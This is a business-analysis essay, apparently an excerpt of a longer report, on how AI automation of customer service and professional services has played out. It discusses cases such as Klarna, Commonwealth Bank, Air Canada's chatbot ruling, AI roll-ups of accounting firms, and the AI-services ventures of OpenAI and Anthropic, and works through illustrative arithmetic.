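Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a customer service assistant with OpenAI. A month later, it said the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that they solved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat enquiries had fallen 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to increase profit by $40m that year.

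Klarna reported these numbers itself, but they are roughly consistent with one another. If 700 agents handled 2.3 million conversations a month, each would handle about 20 an hour. At 11 minutes per conversation, each agent would need to handle almost four at once, which is demanding but possible. The $40m comes to about $57,000 per agent, less than the $80,000 a year that the example firm bills for each employee. Klarna bought most of its customer service from outsourcers, so most of the saving was revenue that those outsourcers lost.

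In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and quality had suffered. Klarna began a trial in which it recruited people to work remotely and flexibly, somewhat like Uber drivers, so that customers could always reach a person. The trial started with only a couple of people and the assistant went on handling most chats, although many reports presented the move as Klarna giving up on AI customer service. By November 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60m.

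Klarna kept the automation but added a human option, even though satisfaction and repeat enquiries, two obvious measures of quality, had both looked good in its first-month figures. Both measures can miss poor service. Average satisfaction can hide a small group of customers with complicated problems, such as a disputed payment, whom the assistant serves badly, and a customer who gives up doesn't count as a repeat enquiry.

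### Salesforce

Salesforce made a larger cut in its own staff. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in late summer 2025 that it had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling so many queries. He said the AI and the human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with similar satisfaction scores.

The cut of about 4,000 support jobs wasn't all layoffs. Salesforce said it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and had moved hundreds of people into sales, consulting and other work. The 44% cut roughly matches the half of conversations that the AI handled, but the AI presumably took the easier half, so its share of the work was probably smaller.

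Salesforce also sells these AI agents, so it had a commercial reason to describe its own use of them as a success. In December 2025 its executives told The Information that they had become less confident in language models over the year, and the company was adding fixed rules to make its agents more predictable. These comments are evidence that an AI agent needs ordinary software around it, for instance to make sure it always asks for an order number before giving a refund. They are weaker evidence of regret over the job cuts, which is how people soon repeated them online. Salesforce didn't announce that it was rehiring the support staff.

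### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank fully reversed its decision to cut customer service jobs. In July 2025, after introducing an AI voice agent, it told 45 staff that their jobs were redundant. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but the Finance Sector Union said calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, said it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant and let the staff keep them.

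Even the bank's own figure was a poor justification for the cuts. If a call takes eight and a half minutes, as in the earlier example, 2,000 calls a week take about 280 hours, which is fewer than ten full-time jobs. The calls would have had to last around 40 minutes each to keep 45 people busy. The 45 may have had other duties, but then a drop in calls was an even weaker reason to cut their jobs.

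### How automation goes too far

A company can make the bank's mistake even with an AI system that works. Suppose a centre gets 10,000 cases a week and staff spend an average of eight and a half minutes on each, or 1,417 hours in total. An AI agent closes 6,000 of them, so the manager cuts staff hours by 60%. But the remaining cases are harder and take 11 minutes each, and 15% of the customers whose cases the AI closed come back and need a person.

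| Per week | What the manager planned for | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI closes | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Customers who come back | 0 | 900 |
| Cases for staff | 4,000 | 4,900 |
| Minutes per case | 8.5 | 11 |
| Staff hours needed | 567 | 898 |

The AI saves 37% of the hours, which could well be worthwhile. But the manager cut 60% of the staff, so the centre has less than two-thirds of the people it needs. Queues grow until enough customers hang up, and the remaining agents deal with difficult, annoyed customers all day, so more of them are likely to leave.

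Waiting times are a poor early warning that a call centre is running short of staff, because they rise slowly at first and then very fast. In the simplest model of a queue, with one agent and random arrivals, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average length of a call, where *u* is the share of the agent's time spent on calls. The average wait is therefore four times the length of a call when the agent is busy 80% of the time, and 19 times when the agent is busy 95% of the time. Waits are much shorter in a centre with many agents, but they rise in the same way as it approaches full capacity. How busy agents are and how much overtime they work are earlier signs of a shortage. At Commonwealth Bank, overtime was visible before the bank withdrew the redundancies.

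The most useful early measure is how many customers come back within a few days about the same problem, including those whose first case the AI closed. A centre has to count them across telephone, chat and email. Otherwise, a customer who gives up on the chatbot and rings instead will look like one success and one new case. The centre should also count each kind of query separately, since a good result on delivery dates can hide a bad one on refunds. This count misses customers who left for good, so someone also needs to read a random sample of the conversations that the AI marked as resolved.

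The share of cases the AI closes is a worse guide, because it rises when the company makes it harder to reach a person. Satisfaction scores can also mislead, as they did in the trial at Taobao. Complaints and lost customers matter more than any of these figures, but they often appear months later, when experienced staff may already have left.

### Who is liable for a wrong answer?

A wrong answer can also cost the company money directly. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot, customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling, but Air Canada refused because its actual policy didn't allow this.

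Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said, and pointed out that the chatbot's answer had included a link to the correct policy. In February 2024 the tribunal ruled against the airline on both points. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, including a chatbot's answers, and that a customer has no reason to check one part of the site against another. It also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

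The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it followed an ordinary principle, since Air Canada would probably also have been liable if an employee had given the same advice. The conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT's release, so it isn't evidence of how often current AI makes such mistakes. But a company that replaces its agents with AI can't expect to avoid liability for the advice the AI gives.

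The sum was small, about US$600, equal to the savings on 500 cases at the $1.20 a case in the earlier example of a large call centre. Most customers who receive a wrong answer never make a claim. The greater danger is that an AI system can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, while an employee who misunderstands a policy misleads only the customers he or she serves. If 5,000 customers each had a valid claim for US$600, the company would owe $3m, more than twice what that call centre saves in a year.

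When an outsourcer runs the AI, the customer will usually claim against the company whose name is on the website. The contract between the two firms determines whether that company can recover the money from the outsourcer. An outsourcer that accepts this risk can sell protection against it as well as labour.

### Do the reversals prove that AI can't do the job?

Commonwealth Bank's case shows that the bank misjudged how much work was left for its staff. It is weak evidence about the quality of the voice agent, which might have been sparing staff some calls all along. Klarna's case is better evidence about quality because its chief executive admitted a problem. However, Klarna responded by offering a person to customers who wanted one, while AI did more of the work overall. Neither reversal shows that the companies would have been better off without AI.

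These cases also aren't typical. Journalists heard about Klarna because it had boasted about its AI, and about Commonwealth Bank because a union fought the cuts. A company that quietly stops replacing agents who leave makes no news if the change goes well, and a company whose service gets worse may never admit it, so the number of published reversals is a poor estimate of how often automation fails.

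Both reversals happened in 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since. Better models should close more cases correctly, but they wouldn't have corrected the bank's miscalculation. The same mistake could cost more as AI improves, because managers will be tempted to cut more staff at once.

TP's results are harder to attribute to a few badly managed projects. If AI could already handle most customer service cheaply and well, TP's clients would have good reason to send it much less work, and its customer service revenue would probably be falling, as its moderation revenue is. Long contracts and caution could partly explain why this hasn't happened yet. TP might also be winning clients from smaller outsourcers while the overall market shrinks, and Concentrix's large technology clients are already cutting back.

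## Can start-ups and new owners do what established firms will not?

Like most established service firms, TP still earns most of its money from people's time. Some outsiders are starting new firms built around AI, and others are buying traditional firms to automate them. AI developers have also begun sending their own engineers to do work that clients used to buy from consultancies. New owners can remove much of the reluctance to automate, but they still need clients' consent and people to check the work. So far, the evidence that any of this is profitable comes mostly from the companies and their investors.

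### Selling finished work

Garfield is an English law firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses law firms in England, authorised it in May 2025. A business that is owed up to £10,000 uploads its invoice, and Garfield's software drafts the letters and court documents. Clients pay per document, starting at £2 for a first reminder, so Garfield loses no revenue by drafting faster.

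Hiring a solicitor at normal rates to chase a £2,000 debt rarely makes sense, so many of Garfield's clients would otherwise have no lawyer. Garfield is therefore an example of what Christensen called new-market disruption, and for now it takes little work from established firms.

The need to check documents limits what Garfield can sell for £2. A solicitor who costs £60 an hour would use up that fee in two minutes. Garfield's co-founder Philip Young planned to check every document at first and later only a sample. Sampling lets some mistakes through, and the firm's solicitors are responsible for them. If one letter in a thousand cost £500 to put right, that would add an average of 50p to the cost of each letter, a quarter of the fee.

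A start-up also has to find its own clients. Garfield can do this online, but a new firm that wanted to audit large companies would find it much harder.

### Buying the clients

A roll-up gets its clients by buying many small firms in one trade and combining them. *The Vertical AI Playbook* (Harrison and Segal, 2025) describes how Metropolis, a Los Angeles company, turned to this approach. Its system uses cameras to recognise cars and charges drivers automatically, but car-park operators were slow to buy it. So in 2022 Metropolis bought an operator with more than 600 garages and installed the system itself.

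Many owners of accounting firms are ready to sell. Numica has raised $21m in equity and debt to buy small American firms from retiring owners and run them on AI, according to *Numica raises $21M to buy accounting firms from retiring US owners* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Private Equity Group Raises $21.5M to Acquire Accounting Firms* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that buyers are now interested in firms that bill as little as $700,000 a year.

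Selling the firm solves the problem of partners who would retire before automation paid off, because the buyer pays them upfront for future profits. The replacement effect remains, since a buyer who has just paid for a firm's existing profit has as much to lose from cannibalisation as the seller had. But the buyer may have more money for engineers, and can use what those engineers build in dozens of firms.

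### What a roll-up has to achieve

Suppose a roll-up pays $10m for an accounting firm with $10m in revenue and a 10% profit margin, which is ten times the firm's profit. Suppose also that later buyers will pay the same multiple.

| | Revenue | Margin | Profit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At purchase | $10m | 10% | $1m | $10m |
| AI cuts costs and prices hold | $10m | 30% | $3m | $30m |
| Competition leaves a 15% margin, revenue unchanged | $10m | 15% | $1.5m | $15m |
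| Competition cuts prices until the margin is 15% | $8.2m | 15% | $1.2m | $12.4m |

The last two rows differ because competition usually lowers prices. If AI cuts the firm's costs from $9m to $7m and its margin is 15%, its revenue falls to $8.2m. To be worth $15m, it would have to win enough extra work to bring its revenue back to $10m.

These values don't include the cost of the software. If it costs $50m to build, a roll-up can recover that from three firms that each gain $20m in value. It needs ten firms if each gains $5m, and 21 if each gains $2.4m. But competition among buyers can raise the price of firms. If each firm cost $15m, the roll-up in the third row would gain nothing even if the software were free.

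Even the best result in the table is only three times the purchase price. Venture capital firms typically aim for ten times their money or more, and Newcomer's *Inside the VC Roll-up Craze That Has Taken Silicon Valley by Storm* raises the possibility that roll-ups will return only two or three times the money invested.

Some investors hope to do better by selling the resulting business as a software company. Benaich and Mrkšić (2025) describe and reject such a plan in *‘AI roll-up’ investors think services firms can trade more like software companies*. Under the plan, the margin rises to 40% and buyers pay 20 times profit, measured before interest, tax and depreciation. The firm with $10m in revenue would then be worth $80m. At six times profit, which they give as the usual price for an outsourcer, it would be worth $24m. Most of the gain therefore depends on buyers valuing a service firm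 as a software company.

Stock-market investors weren't doing that in mid-2025. They valued outsourcers that had invested heavily in AI, such as Genpact and Infosys, at 5 to 23 times profit, and software companies at 22 to 92 times. Mrkšić has an interest in the argument because he runs PolyAI, which sells call-centre software, but these valuations come from public markets.

Debt makes a disappointing margin more dangerous. If the roll-up borrows $6m of the $10m at 10%, it owes $600,000 a year in interest. Losing 5% of the firm's revenue without cutting costs would reduce profit to $500,000, which wouldn't cover that. Thrasio, which bought small online sellers, was worth nearly $10bn in 2021 and filed for bankruptcy in 2024, which Harrison and Segal blame on falling sales and the cost of its debt. Like the roll-up, Thrasio relied on a central team to run many small businesses better than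 their founders had, though it wasn't automating services with AI.

### What investors report

The American venture capital firm General Catalyst has a $1.5bn programme that builds AI software for a trade and then buys firms that will use it. General Catalyst considered 70 kinds of service and chose ten, according to Sourcery's *Inside General Catalyst’s $1.5B AI Roll-Up Engine*, which is based on an interview with the programme's head. By late 2025 it had helped create at least ten such companies, including Titan in IT services, Eudia in law and Long Lake, which manages homeowners' associations.

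Sourcery reports that companies in the programme have begun to double their profit margins within 12 months, and that some reached $100m in annual profit in under two years. The $100m figure is poor evidence of AI's effect, because a roll-up that spends $1bn on a hundred firms, each earning $1m a year, has $100m in annual profit before it automates anything. A doubled margin is more relevant, but higher prices or shared offices could also produce it.

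Investors also claim that Titan automated 38% of typical tasks in pilots. The share of working hours saved could be smaller, because most of those tasks may have been quick ones, such as resetting passwords. If the automated tasks took up 15% of staff time, Titan could save at most 15% of the hours.

Thrive Holdings is a larger example. The investor Joshua Kushner separated it from his venture firm, Thrive Capital, in 2025. That December, OpenAI (2025) announced that it had taken a stake in Thrive Holdings and would place researchers and engineers in its companies. In August 2026 Thrive Holdings raised more than $2bn from SoftBank and others at a valuation of $12bn, according to The Next Web's *Josh Kushner raised $2bn to buy the companies AI is coming for* (2026). It owns more than 70 businesses, including over 50 accounting firms in a group called Current and about 20 IT companies in a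 group called Shield.

If the $12bn valuation includes the $2bn of new money, investors valued the rest of Thrive at about $10bn. At ten times annual profit, that would require $1bn of profit, or $3.3bn of revenue at a 30% margin. Crete, an accounting group that Thrive backs, had revenue of more than $300m, according to PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026).

Thrive's performance figures are unaudited and have no published baseline, as The Next Web notes. Shield, for example, says its tools resolve help-desk requests 36 times faster. That would be true of a request that used to take three hours, mostly in a queue, and now takes five minutes, even though the technician may have saved only a few minutes of work.

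Dwelly, a London company that buys rental agencies, says one of its property managers can now look after more than 300 homes, up from about 100. It manages 15,000 properties, which bring in £350m a year in rent. If that ratio applied to all of them, it would need 50 managers instead of 150. Suppose a manager costs £40,000 a year and Dwelly's fees are 10% of the rent. The saving would be £4m on revenue of £35m, or about 11 percentage points of margin. That would be a considerable gain, but it wouldn't be enough on its own to raise a 10% margin to 30%.

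### The tax pilot

Engineers from OpenAI and Thrive describe one project in enough detail to check it against the roll-up arithmetic. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani et al., 2026) reports that their software processed 7,000 tax returns for Crete's firms in one season. An accountant uploads the client's documents, the software fills in the return, and the accountant corrects and approves it.

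The software cut preparation time by about a third, so an accountant could handle about 50% more returns in the same hours.

The accuracy figure, "up to 97%", describes the best case. At launch, the software completed at least 75% of the fields correctly on only a quarter of returns, and within six weeks it did so on 86%. About one return in seven still had more than a quarter of its fields wrong or missing, which an accountant had to fix. One senior accountant cut her tax preparation from 180 hours to 15, but the average saving was a third, so her experience wasn't typical.

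Suppose the $10m firm spends $6m on pay, half of it for time spent preparing tax returns. Saving a third of that time is worth $1m a year, before the cost of the AI. If prices hold, and the firm cuts the saved hours or fills them with paid work, its margin rises from 10% to 20%. To reach 30% through labour savings alone, it would have to save a third of all its staff time.

Ownership did help Thrive improve the software. The system records what it proposed, what the accountant changed and what the firm filed. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then uses repeated mistakes to suggest fixes for engineers to review. A software vendor might struggle to get such detailed records from its customers. But a large tax-software company can collect corrections from many more returns, so Thrive's advantage may not last.

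### AI developers as consultants

OpenAI also sells services directly. In May 2026 it launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, with more than $4bn of investment. DeployCo's engineers work inside a client's business, choose a few processes with its managers and build AI systems to run them. To staff DeployCo, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists (OpenAI, 2026). By July it was buying another firm, Northslope (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*).

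Anthropic's equivalent is Ode, which it formed with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. According to *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (Millward, 2026), Ode has $1.5bn in commitments and has also bought smaller firms, most recently Casper Studios. Its intended customers are mid-sized companies that lack the engineers to build their own systems.

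Both ventures compete with consultancies and IT outsourcers, but the developers also need those firms to help sell their models. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) stresses that partners such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC lead the work for the largest companies. If Ode took too many of these partners' clients, the partners could recommend another developer's model. So AI developers also have existing revenue to protect, though it comes from models rather than consultants' hours.

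McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini have invested in DeployCo. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) suggests they may learn more about OpenAI's plans, or may be helping to fund their own replacement. Either way, a share of DeployCo's profits would partly make up for any work they lost to it. The $14bn valuation is weak evidence of DeployCo's prospects, because OpenAI guarantees investors a minimum return of 17.5% in exchange for a cap on their profits.

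Like the firms they compete with, the new ventures sell the work of skilled people, and they are still working out how to hire enough engineers and what to charge, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. Most of Ode's clients pay a fixed fee, and fewer than 10% pay bonuses tied to results, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an AI-written news summary. Ode wants more of its income to depend on results and has no existing hourly business to protect, so its slow progress suggests that outcome pricing is hard to arrange even for a willing firm.

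In one project, Ode charged the software company LogicGate a fixed fee of a few million dollars to build an agent that cut the time to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer. LogicGate owns the agent and sells it to other companies without paying Ode a royalty. Thrive, by contrast, owns the firms that use what its engineers build, so it keeps the savings.

DeployCo and Ode are also small compared with the firms they might replace. DeployCo gained about 150 people from Tomoro, while TCS alone employs almost 600,000. For the next few years, the developers may affect outsourcers mainly by teaching clients to do the work themselves.

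### Who may own a professional firm

In most American states, only lawyers may own a law firm or share in its fees. Arizona dropped that restriction in 2021, and Eudia opened a law firm there in 2025. An investor who wants to buy and combine law firms across the United States would therefore need a more complicated arrangement, such as a company that sells services to lawyer-owned firms. England and Wales allow outside owners with a licence.

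American accounting already works this way. States generally require qualified accountants to own most of any firm that signs audits, so investors split the business in two. The accountants keep the audit practice, and the investors buy the rest, which supplies the practice with staff and technology for a fee. The accountants still decide how to carry out each audit. Independence rules prevent them from auditing companies that their investors control, so the practice can lose clients if an investor has many holdings.

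Most states don't require a professional licence to prepare tax returns or run a help desk, so investors can buy and change these businesses more easily. Thrive's next target, permits for data centres, factories and other infrastructure, will be harder. Its software may prepare applications faster, but The Next Web points out that Thrive doesn't control the officials who decide on them.

### What a new owner still can't decide

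PolyAI considered buying call centres in 2019, but decided against it after spending six months on the question and visiting more than ten centres. It concluded in its board papers that outsourcers were "not trusted to innovate, not rewarded for innovating, and not allowed to innovate". A new owner can change the rewards, but still can't automate the work without the approval of the client, which also controls the systems.

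Benaich and Mrkšić add that outsourcing contracts, which once ran for ten years, now often last three or less. If the large call centre in the earlier example spent $3m on changing over and then saved $1.2m a year, it would be $9m ahead after ten years but only $600,000 ahead after three, even if it kept all the savings.

Clients may also leave when a firm is sold. An accountant's clients have often dealt with the same person for years, and that person may now be retiring. If a fifth of the clients leave and costs fall in proportion, the $10m firm is worth only $8m at its old margin. A buyer can protect itself by paying part of the price later, provided the clients stay. Until the final payment, though, the seller has a reason to resist any change that might annoy clients, which brings back some of the firm's old reluctance to automate.

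Rivals can rent the same AI models, including OpenAI's, so competition may force firms to pass much of the saving on to clients. New ownership is most useful where a firm controls its own methods and has many small clients, as in tax preparation, because the main obstacles to automation there may be the firm's own reluctance and lack of money. In a call centre with a few large clients, a willing owner still has to persuade each client to allow the change and to let the centre keep enough of the savings to pay for it.

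## How can an established firm change over?

An established firm that stays independent has to make the change with the partners, staff and contracts it already has. It can automate work inside its existing contracts, set up a separate unit, buy a firm built around AI, move its staff to work that clients still want done by people, or gradually wind down the old business while taking cash out of it. A large firm may well choose different options for different parts of its business.

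### The options

Automating inside existing contracts is usually the cheapest way to start, because the firm already has the clients and its staff can recognise mistakes. It works best on fixed-price contracts with years left to run. A firm that bills by the hour has to renegotiate the price first. The main weakness is that people tend to add AI to the process they know instead of redesigning it.

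A separate unit can set its own prices. If a law firm offers one client a cheap AI-drafted contract, its other clients will want the same deal. A unit with its own name and staff can sell that contract without forcing the parent to reprice everything. The unit's managers also have no old revenue to protect. However, the unit has to find clients and build a reputation, which the parent already has.

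Buying an AI-based firm saves time, but the buyer has to earn back the price. Suppose such a firm costs $30m and makes a profit of $1m a year on its own. To earn a 10% return, the buyer has to add $2m a year in profit by selling the product to its own clients or using it in its own work. If the buyer can't get its clients' consent, it has paid $30m for a firm that makes $1m a year, and the engineers it wanted may leave.

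Moving to work that needs people suits a firm whose clients value its judgment, as Merrill Lynch's clients did when it turned from trading to advice. But there may not be enough of this work. If it occupies 100 of the example firm's 1,000 staff, doubling it would make room for only 100 more people, while AI that removes 30% of all hours would free up 300.

Running the old business down means investing and hiring as little as possible and collecting the profits while clients stay. This can be the best choice for a firm that has few advantages in the new market, or that has waited until many rivals have already switched. The firm still has to serve its contracts and pay severance. It could sell itself instead, but a buyer that expects the profits to disappear will offer little unless it thinks it can change the firm over more cheaply than the firm could itself.

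### Hold on or switch?

Suppose a firm can either hold on to its old way of working or switch to AI now, with the following profits.

| $m | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding on | 12 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Switching | −5 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Holding on, total so far | 12 | 22 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Switching, total so far | −5 | 0 | 10 | 23 | 38 |

Over five years, switching earns $38m and holding on earns $32m. But the profits from switching come later, so they are worth less today. If the firm discounts profits at 5% a year, treating each year's profit as arriving at year end, switching is worth $30.9m and holding on $29.0m. At 10%, switching is worth $25.3m and holding on $26.5m. The two are equal at a rate just under 8%, so a firm that has to borrow at a high rate, or that doubts its own forecasts, could reasonably hold on.

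But the five-year comparison is biased against switching because it ends just as the new business reaches its highest profit. If switching earns another $15m in year six and holding on earns nothing, switching is worth more at any discount rate up to about 20%. At a 10% rate, a year-six profit of just over $2m would be enough.

But a partner who retires after year three would vote against switching, because by then the firm would have earned $29m without switching and $10m with it. Cumulative earnings from switching don't catch up until year five, so a partner who leaves in year four would also vote against it.

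The firm could also wait a year before switching. If it then earns the same profits from switching as it would have earned by switching now, it makes $35m over five years, which is less than switching now but more than never switching. It might earn less, because some clients may have left by then. Each year of waiting also leaves the firm less money to pay for the switch. A firm that waits until its profit has fallen to $3m may have to borrow to cover the first year's loss.

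The result depends most on how quickly the old business declines. If its profit fell half as fast, holding on would earn $46m over the five years, much more than switching would. Managers at the Indian IT companies can judge the speed of decline each quarter from the discounts clients demand at renewal. A law firm whose rates are still rising has much less reason to expect a fast decline.

### Pay and targets that reward delay

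Partners usually receive a share of each year's profit, and when they leave, many get back only the capital they put in. A shareholder in a listed company can sell shares whose price already reflects expected profits, so retiring before those profits arrive matters less. In the example, the partners would go from sharing $12m in the first year to contributing or borrowing $5m.

The firm could compensate the partners who lose by the switch. A partner with a 5% share who leaves after year three receives $1.45m if the firm holds on and $0.5m if it switches. Paying that partner the $950,000 difference would cost less than $1.25m, which is 5% of the extra profit in years four and five. The remaining partners would still gain, provided the forecast was right. If it was wrong, they would owe the money anyway, so the firm might tie part of the payment to the new business's results.

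Many firms also credit partners with the fees from clients they bring in. If the credit is 10% of those fees and AI lets the firm cut a client's bill from $1m to $800,000, the partner loses $20,000, even if the firm's profit on the job rises.

Sales commissions based on revenue can also discourage salespeople from selling automated services. Suppose a five-year outsourcing contract sells for $50m at a 20% margin, while an automated version sells for $35m at a 35% margin. The firm earns $10m from the first and $12.25m from the second, but a salesperson on a 2% commission earns $1m from the first and only $700,000 from the second. If the commission were 10% of profit instead, the salesperson would earn $1m from the first and $1.225m from the second.

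Utilisation targets discourage the people who would build the new tools. A consultant with an 80% target has to bill 1,600 of 2,000 paid hours. If she spends 200 of those billable hours on a tool that saves her colleagues thousands of hours, her utilisation drops to 70%. Her manager's figures also fall if the tools work. If AI removes 30% of the hours from the same work and nobody leaves, the team's utilisation drops from 80% to 56%. Profit per job, with an allowance for approved development time, would be a better target.

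Some firms have begun to adjust. In late 2025 the American law firm Ropes & Gray started letting first-year associates count about 400 hours of AI training and experiments towards their yearly target of 1,900 hours, so this time no longer puts them behind. Accenture told senior staff that promotion would depend partly on regular use of its AI tools, the Financial Times reported in February 2026. Accenture's policy is easier to game, because a person can log in to a tool every day without saving any time.

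Neither of these changes affects how partners share profits. James O'Dowd, writing in Bloomberg Government, says partner groups are becoming smaller and more accountable for results, but gives no figures. He thinks much of the resistance comes from people in their thirties and forties who trained for a partner's role that is disappearing. This problem differs from early retirement because these people will still be at the firm when the change brings benefits. They need to know what the new role is and whether they can get it.

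### Should the new business be separate?

Christensen advised incumbents to put a disruptive business in a separate unit, small enough for small markets to matter to it and free to compete with its parent. His best example is Quantum, which made 8-inch disk drives. In 1984 several employees left to make a 3.5-inch drive for personal computers, and Quantum financed their company, Plus Development, in return for 80% of it. When sales of 8-inch drives collapsed, sales from Plus replaced the lost revenue. Quantum then bought the other 20% and put Plus's executives in charge of the whole company.

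Managers of a separate unit don't have to worry about cannibalisation, but the group's owners still bear the cost. In the earlier pre-emption example, the group would earn $11m a year if its own unit took the entrant's place. That is much more than the $5m it would earn if a rival entered, but less than the $12m it would earn if no entrant were coming, or the $15m if it automated the main business and kept the entrant out. So a separate unit makes sense when a rival would otherwise take the business and the parent can't change itself.

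In his 2016 book *The Disruption Dilemma*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that setting up an independent unit postpones the conflict with the parent but does not resolve it. Once the new unit is good enough for the parent's main clients, senior managers have to decide who gets those clients and the money to serve them. A company that has kept the two apart may also lack people who understand how the old and new methods fit together. Gans favours integrating the teams, although he accepts that this can make a company slower to bring out any one innovation.

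Quantum avoided much of this conflict because Plus had different customers at first. A call centre that automates queries for its existing clients would face the conflict immediately.

Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman's 2004 study of 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation supports a mixture of the two. When the new business had its own unit but its head belonged to the same senior team as the heads of the old business, more than 90% of attempts succeeded. Most teams inside the existing organisation failed, as did most independent teams without that link to senior management. The comparison isn't a fair test, because companies may have given this arrangement to their most promising ideas, but the difference is large.

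*USA Today* first set up its website as a separate operation, which struggled to get money from the newspaper. Its publisher, Tom Curley, later kept the website's staff separate but brought its head into the senior team and replaced executives who wouldn't cooperate. He also tied bonuses to results across print, television and the web, which gave the newspaper's managers a reason to help the website.

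In 2004, Costas Markides and Constantinos Charitou thought the right structure depends on how much a company's old and new businesses conflict and how similar they are. If they conflict badly and have little in common, the company should keep them apart. If they are similar and conflict little, it should combine them. If they are similar but conflict badly, Markides and Charitou suggest starting the new business as a separate unit and merging it gradually.

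Most AI services that replace a firm's existing work are of this last kind. The old and new services need the same client records and the same experts to catch mistakes, but their prices and pay conflict. A firm could therefore give the new service its own prices, sales staff and profit target, let it borrow experts from the parent, and set a date for deciding whether to merge the two businesses. A service for people who were never the firm's clients, such as Garfield's service for small debt claims, can stay separate for longer.

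### Accenture's reorganisation

Accenture, the largest listed consulting and IT services company, integrated its services on 1 September 2025 by launching Reinvention Services, a single unit that sells and delivers everything the company offers. In Accenture's *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2025 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2025), chief executive Julie Sweet says nearly 80% of its large deals already combined several services. According to Accenture's fact sheet, the unit has seven groups that match the way clients buy, such as finance and cybersecurity, and three that develop skills and tools for all of them.

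The company also began a six-month programme to sell two acquisitions and dismiss people it thought it couldn't retrain for the skills it needed. It planned to spend $865m, but charged $615m in the programme's first quarter and, according to StockStory (2025), $308m in the next, about $923m in total. *Accenture’s $865 million reinvention includes saying goodbye to people* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Accenture expected to save more than $1bn and reinvest it.

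The table compares the financial year before the reorganisation with the year after.

| Year to August | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $69.7bn | $74.2bn |
| Growth in local currency | 7% | 5% |
| Operating margin before one-off costs | 15.6% | 15.8% |
| Staff | 779,000 | 814,000 |
| AI and data specialists | 77,000 | 110,000 |
| Spending on acquisitions | $1.5bn | $4.9bn |

The 2026 margin and acquisition figures come from AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings*, a machine-written summary of the results call. The latest number of specialists comes from Business Standard's *Accenture bets on AI, targets mid-single-digit growth for next two years* (2026).

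The reorganisation did no obvious damage, but Accenture grew more slowly after it than before. Accenture (2026) estimates that cuts in American federal spending took one percentage point off its growth in 2026, which explains part of the slowdown. More of its growth also came from acquisitions. The company expects to grow by 3% to 6% in the current year, with acquisitions providing 2 to 2.5 points, so the existing business may grow by as little as 0.5%.

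*Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026) reports that Sweet credits AI with raising revenue per employee. Revenue per employee rose about 2% in dollars, from roughly $89,500 to $91,200. But staff numbers grew 4.5% and revenue grew 5% in local currency, so most of the increase came from exchange rates. If AI is saving Accenture's staff a lot of time, either the company is using that time for extra work that clients don't pay extra for, or its prices are falling. AlphaSense's summary gives some evidence of falling prices. It mentions lower prices in many areas in the last quarter, although prices were stable over the year.

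Accenture can afford to automate inside its contracts because fixed-price work, including outcome pricing, makes up more than 65% of its new bookings. It is also buying businesses that don't charge for people's time, such as Ookla, which sells data on internet network performance. At an investor day in October, Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, acknowledged that AI efficiencies could affect the company "more than ever before", but said she expected new demand to far exceed the work lost.

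One bad quarter would have been a poor reason for Accenture to reverse course. In June, *Accenture postQ* (Jain and Khandelwal, 2026) pointed to weak bookings, especially in managed services, where Accenture runs part of a client's operations. The company then forecast growth of 3% to 4% for the year, but it ended the year with 5% growth and record quarterly bookings in managed services.

### PwC's smaller workforce

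The accounting and consulting firm PwC raised its British partners' profits while cutting staff. Its British group, which includes the Middle East, reduced its average headcount from about 35,430 to 31,206 in the year to June 2026, according to Business Quarter's *PwC group revenue falls three per cent* (2026). Revenue fell 3% to £6.16bn, but average profit per UK partner rose 8% to £935,000. Revenue per employee rose about 10%, from £179,000 to £197,000.

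There are simpler explanations for this than AI, although it looks like what AI could do for a partnership. Revenue in the Middle East fell about 15% because of war and weaker markets, while revenue in the UK alone grew about 2%. Consulting revenue across the group fell about 10%, and large consultancies had also hired heavily after the pandemic. The Irish Times' *PwC UK revenues slide for first time in more than a decade* (2026) also links the fall in revenue to the slump in Middle East consulting.

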